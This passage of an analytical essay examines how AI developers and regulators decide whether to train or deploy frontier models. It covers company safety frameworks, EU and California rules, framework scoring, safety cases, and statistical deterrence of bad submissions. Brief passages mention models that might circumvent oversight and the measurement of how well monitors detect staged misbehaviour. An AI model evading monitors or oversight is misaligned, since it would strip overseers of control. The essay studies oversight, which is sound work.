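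The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist have to approve a run. thezvi would add the board and ordinary technical staff, so that the veto does not rest with one level of management. He also doubts that fully carrying out the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

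OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extends the reviews to research, use by employees and release. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, and allows no live internet access, because it cannot yet count on a model's good intentions. Its advisory group "may" review these judgements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

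On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argues that these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards at each successive capability threshold. The test at the first threshold would be monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out. Altman calls it "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

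### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for a system's capabilities. Version 3, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

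The trigger for a stop now depends on how far ahead Anthropic is as well as on how dangerous its system is, and Anthropic judges both. A reasonable argument for the change is that stopping alone may not reduce the risk if a rival is almost certain to go ahead.

InfoCom reports that Anthropic says it decided on the six-week delay in training its next models independently of any security incident. A delay that was not forced by an accident is better evidence for premise 5 than most of OpenAI's pauses. However, nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it has met its own condition for resuming.

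Anthropic's risk reports describe risk in words rather than probabilities. In October 2025, Anthropic rated the risk that Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions as very low but not completely negligible, and it used almost the same phrase in a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. Readers may interpret that phrase differently. Under a bound of one in 10,000, someone who took it to mean one in 1,000 would stop, while someone who took it to mean one in a million would continue. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change avoids some of this confusion by attaching ranges to its words, with "very unlikely" covering everything below 10%.

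The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without additional safeguards. The company tests for a lower alert threshold, which gives it some warning. When a model reaches the threshold, company councils review and approve a response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). According to the same comparison, Anthropic's 2025 policy referred high-risk cases to the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. The policy also required an "affirmative case" that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned models to "acceptable levels", and insiders at both companies decide what is acceptable.

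### What governments ask for

The companies wrote most of these frameworks to keep a voluntary promise that 16 AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds and could define them by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors.

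The European Union's code of practice comes closest to requiring a probability. Companies that sign it must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, including loss of control, which is one of four risks they must all assess. But they may express the estimate as a number, a range or a word such as "moderate". They must also define in advance which risks they will accept, using levels based on capabilities and including a safety margin. They may proceed only if they find the risk acceptable by these criteria.

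The code therefore specifies the form of a go/no-go rule but lets the company set the limit. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That gives the Commission some leverage over a company whose criteria are plainly too lax, though it has no official number to compare them with.

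California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. If releasing a system a month early were worth $100 million, a company certain to be caught for one violation would still lose at most 1% of its gain. The law also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a commitment to "consider" a pause is hard to violate.

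The effect of these laws on the decision to train a model is less clear. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 describes how the company meets both sets of rules. It covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models in internal use that might circumvent oversight, whereas a rule for scaling has to apply before such a model exists.

### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined how firmly such documents bind the companies. They assessed 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each framework a percentage score on each criterion, with quotations and reasons. Total scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

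They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks on every criterion.

| Area | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risk | 17% | 39% |

Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but they have much less to copy on risk analysis, which includes deciding how much risk to accept. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Measures against loss of control were especially undeveloped, and most companies described research they hoped to do.

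Under the standard behind these scores, a company should state its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity, pair each level of danger with a required level of protection, and pause if it cannot provide that protection. A company that thinks no credible probability exists will score badly for a principled reason. That excuses only part of the low scores, because Stelling and colleagues also looked for measurable conditions that were not numerical and seldom found them. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, that they assessed whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that a company may do more or less than it writes. Their scores predate the changes of 2026.

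The most important finding for premise 5 is that most companies wrote only that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate", and it was unclear who had the final say. Several measured their risk against that of competitors, which lets standards fall across the industry at once. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

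### Three substitutes for a probability

With a capability threshold, the developer doesn't have to predict what a system will do, but the threshold hides the tolerance for risk that Raman and colleagues pointed out. Capability is also hard to measure. OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other evaluations, and calls it "our closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity depends on how a company divides text into pieces. If one company's pieces average four characters and its model has a perplexity of 8, an equally good model that uses five-character pieces would have a perplexity of about 13.5. Companies could correct for this by measuring per character, but they would also have to use the same texts. InfoCom reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, grants that the values are difficult to compare between laboratories and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning.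 A company could therefore make its systems much more capable without crossing a threshold based on perplexity. OpenAI has published its perplexity figures over time, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

A threshold also works only if the developer tests often enough to notice when a system crosses it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) compares how much the companies' frameworks at the time let effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grow between tests. OpenAI allowed a doubling, Anthropic a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind a sixfold one. During a hundredfold increase, they would test six, three and two times respectively. A dangerous ability that appeared between tests would go unnoticed until the next one.

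A safety case is more flexible. The developer argues that a system is acceptably safe in a given context, which is the standard given in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The paper traces the method to safety-critical industries. For AI, the developer usually argues that the system can't do serious harm, that the safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. A critic can attack a particular step, which is more useful than disputing a bare percentage. The developer can also combine measured results with reasoning about what can't be measured.

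A safety case leaves open what "acceptably" safe means. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as interchangeable with "does not pose unacceptable risk", which still doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. Suppose two reviewers read the same case and both put the remaining risk at 0.5%. If one accepts anything below 1% and the other nothing above 0.01%, they will reach opposite verdicts even though they agree on the whole argument. The argument itself may also be flawed, as was possible with the physicists' reports on colliders. Leaving out the final number makes this problem harder to see but doesn't reduce it. A safety case can include a number, however, and in the nuclear industry it often does.

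The third substitute is a conditional ban. The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. This would put the burden of proof on those who want to build it. It would also take the decision away from the developer, which neither of the other substitutes does by itself.

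A ban that ends when scientists reach a consensus still requires somebody to decide which scientists count, how many must agree and what they are agreeing to. Suppose the ban ended once 90% of a panel said that a system could be controlled. One member might say yes despite estimating a 2% risk, and another might say no because of a 0.1% risk, since each would apply their own limit to their own estimate. The panel could also be unanimous and wrong. Still, requiring broad agreement makes it harder for one optimistic team to decide for everyone, and expert estimates vary so widely today that the ban would stay in place for now.

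OpenAI has adopted similar language about AI that improves itself without human involvement. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that nobody should pursue this "unless and until it can be done safely", and that the decision must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices. This condition is weaker than a ban unless someone other than the developer decides whether it has been met.

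These substitutes can be combined. Under OpenAI's November proposal, a capability threshold determines when a developer must present an argument, and evidence on monitorability determines whether the argument succeeds. Monitorability makes sense for the first threshold because testers can partly measure it, by staging misbehaviour and counting how often the monitors catch it. According to OpenAI, models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, so the requirement might hold a developer back. That would happen only if the parties agreed on a pass mark, and choosing 99% would mean judging that it is acceptable for monitors to miss 1% of the misbehaviour.

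### When the developer benefits from a pass

Whichever substitute a regulator chooses, the developer usually produces the evidence. The developer knows more about the system than the regulator does, and it benefits if the system passes. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees warned executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees spoke anonymously, but the reporters saw the messages.

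David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned and wrote that the company was not nearly careful enough as it rushed from one launch to the next. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to, according to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. Both statements may be true, because a company can stop after a serious incident and still have hurried the tests that might have prevented it.

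Statisticians have studied how a regulator can set terms that make it unprofitable to submit a bad product. In Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, a company pays a fixed cost C to enter a testing programme. It then runs trials one after another, may stop whenever it likes, and receives a reward R that depends on the results. The company may know whether its product is bad, but the regulator does not. The terms deter bad products if, for every bad product and every strategy for stopping,

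expected value of R ≤ C

A company with a bad product then cannot expect to profit, no matter how it chooses when to stop. Chugg and colleagues prove that, when the regulator pays the reward at the end, the terms guarantee this if and only if R/C is an e-process, like the sceptic's wealth in the earlier betting game. In effect, the company bets its entry cost against the claim that its product is bad, and the reward is its payout.

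The regulator can also pay in stages, as when a drug company may sell to a few patients first and to more as results come in. It sets levels of evidence a₁, a₂ and so on, and pays rⱼ when the evidence first reaches aⱼ. By Ville's inequality, a bad product has at most a 1/aⱼ chance of ever getting there, so the terms deter bad products if

r₁/a₁ + r₂/a₂ + … ≤ C

Suppose that entry costs $10 million and that "unsafe" again means incidents in 1% of trials and "safe" means incidents in 0.1%. The payments below are invented.

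| Evidence | Clean trials needed | Payment | Most that an unsafe system can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 255 | $20 million | $2 million |
| 100 | 509 | $300 million | $3 million |
| 1,000 | 764 | $5 billion | $5 million |

A company that pays $10 million to enter can expect to get back at most that amount if its system is unsafe, but it will eventually collect all $5.32 billion if the system is safe and testing continues.

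If a single pass is worth V to the developer, the same condition requires evidence of at least V/C. If a pass is worth $50 billion and the tests cost $5 million, the evidence has to reach 10,000, which takes 1,018 clean trials and allows a false-go rate of at most 0.01%. The earlier calculation, based on the harm of each error, gave a threshold of 1,000 for someone who began with even odds. A regulator should use whichever threshold is higher. Very valuable systems with cheap tests need the strictest standard, because a developer can afford to enter a bad system and hope it passes by luck. The regulator could instead charge more for entry. If the developer had to pay again for each retrained version, the fee would also discourage it from retraining a model until it passed.

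The result assumes that the data come from real trials of the product, so it does not hold if a developer chooses easy trials or leaves out those with bad results. It also assumes that the regulator controls the reward, but an AI developer can profit from a system that it uses internally and never submits. The terms deter only a company that suspects its system is unsafe. A company that mistakenly believes its system is safe will still submit it, and although its expected reward is capped, there is no cap on the harm if the regulator wrongly approves the system.

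### Outside evaluators and fixed thresholds

An outside evaluator who chooses the trials and counts all of them can deal with some of the dishonesty that the theorem leaves out. The European code already requires independent evaluation of many models. Altman has said he is "excited by ideas like independent auditors", and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi.

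An evaluator's findings can depend heavily on who pays the evaluator. Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent checks found that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. Standards bodies for AI could copy all of these measures. If developers instead picked and paid their own evaluators, as the factories in Gujarat did, they would have reason to prefer evaluators who find few problems.

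Pollution auditors could return with their own instruments, but an AI evaluator depends on the developer for access to the model, its internal records and enough time. The developer may also give the evaluator a different version from the one it goes on to train. Even an honest, well-funded evaluator cannot measure what no available test reveals, and AISI's test in July 2026 showed that outside testing carries its own risks. Independence addresses the first half of premise 5, truthful reporting. The second half requires someone who can order a stop. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes both for a hypothetical government project. A team separate from the people who manage the risk would estimate the probability of catastrophe at every checkpoint, and a board would have legal authority to refuse the next training run.

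Fixing the threshold in advance prevents a developer from seeing the results first and then deciding they are good enough, but it does little if the developer can rewrite the threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause. A threshold constrains a developer only if changing it requires someone else's consent, or at least a public explanation well before the next decision.

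Thresholds fixed in advance can also fail to cover problems that nobody foresaw. OpenAI paused staff access to its long-running model because of failures that its existing tests did not cover, and a rule that allowed stops only for listed reasons would have kept the model in use. To avoid this, a developer should have to meet every published condition before it continues, but be free to stop for any reason, including a concern that an employee has just raised.
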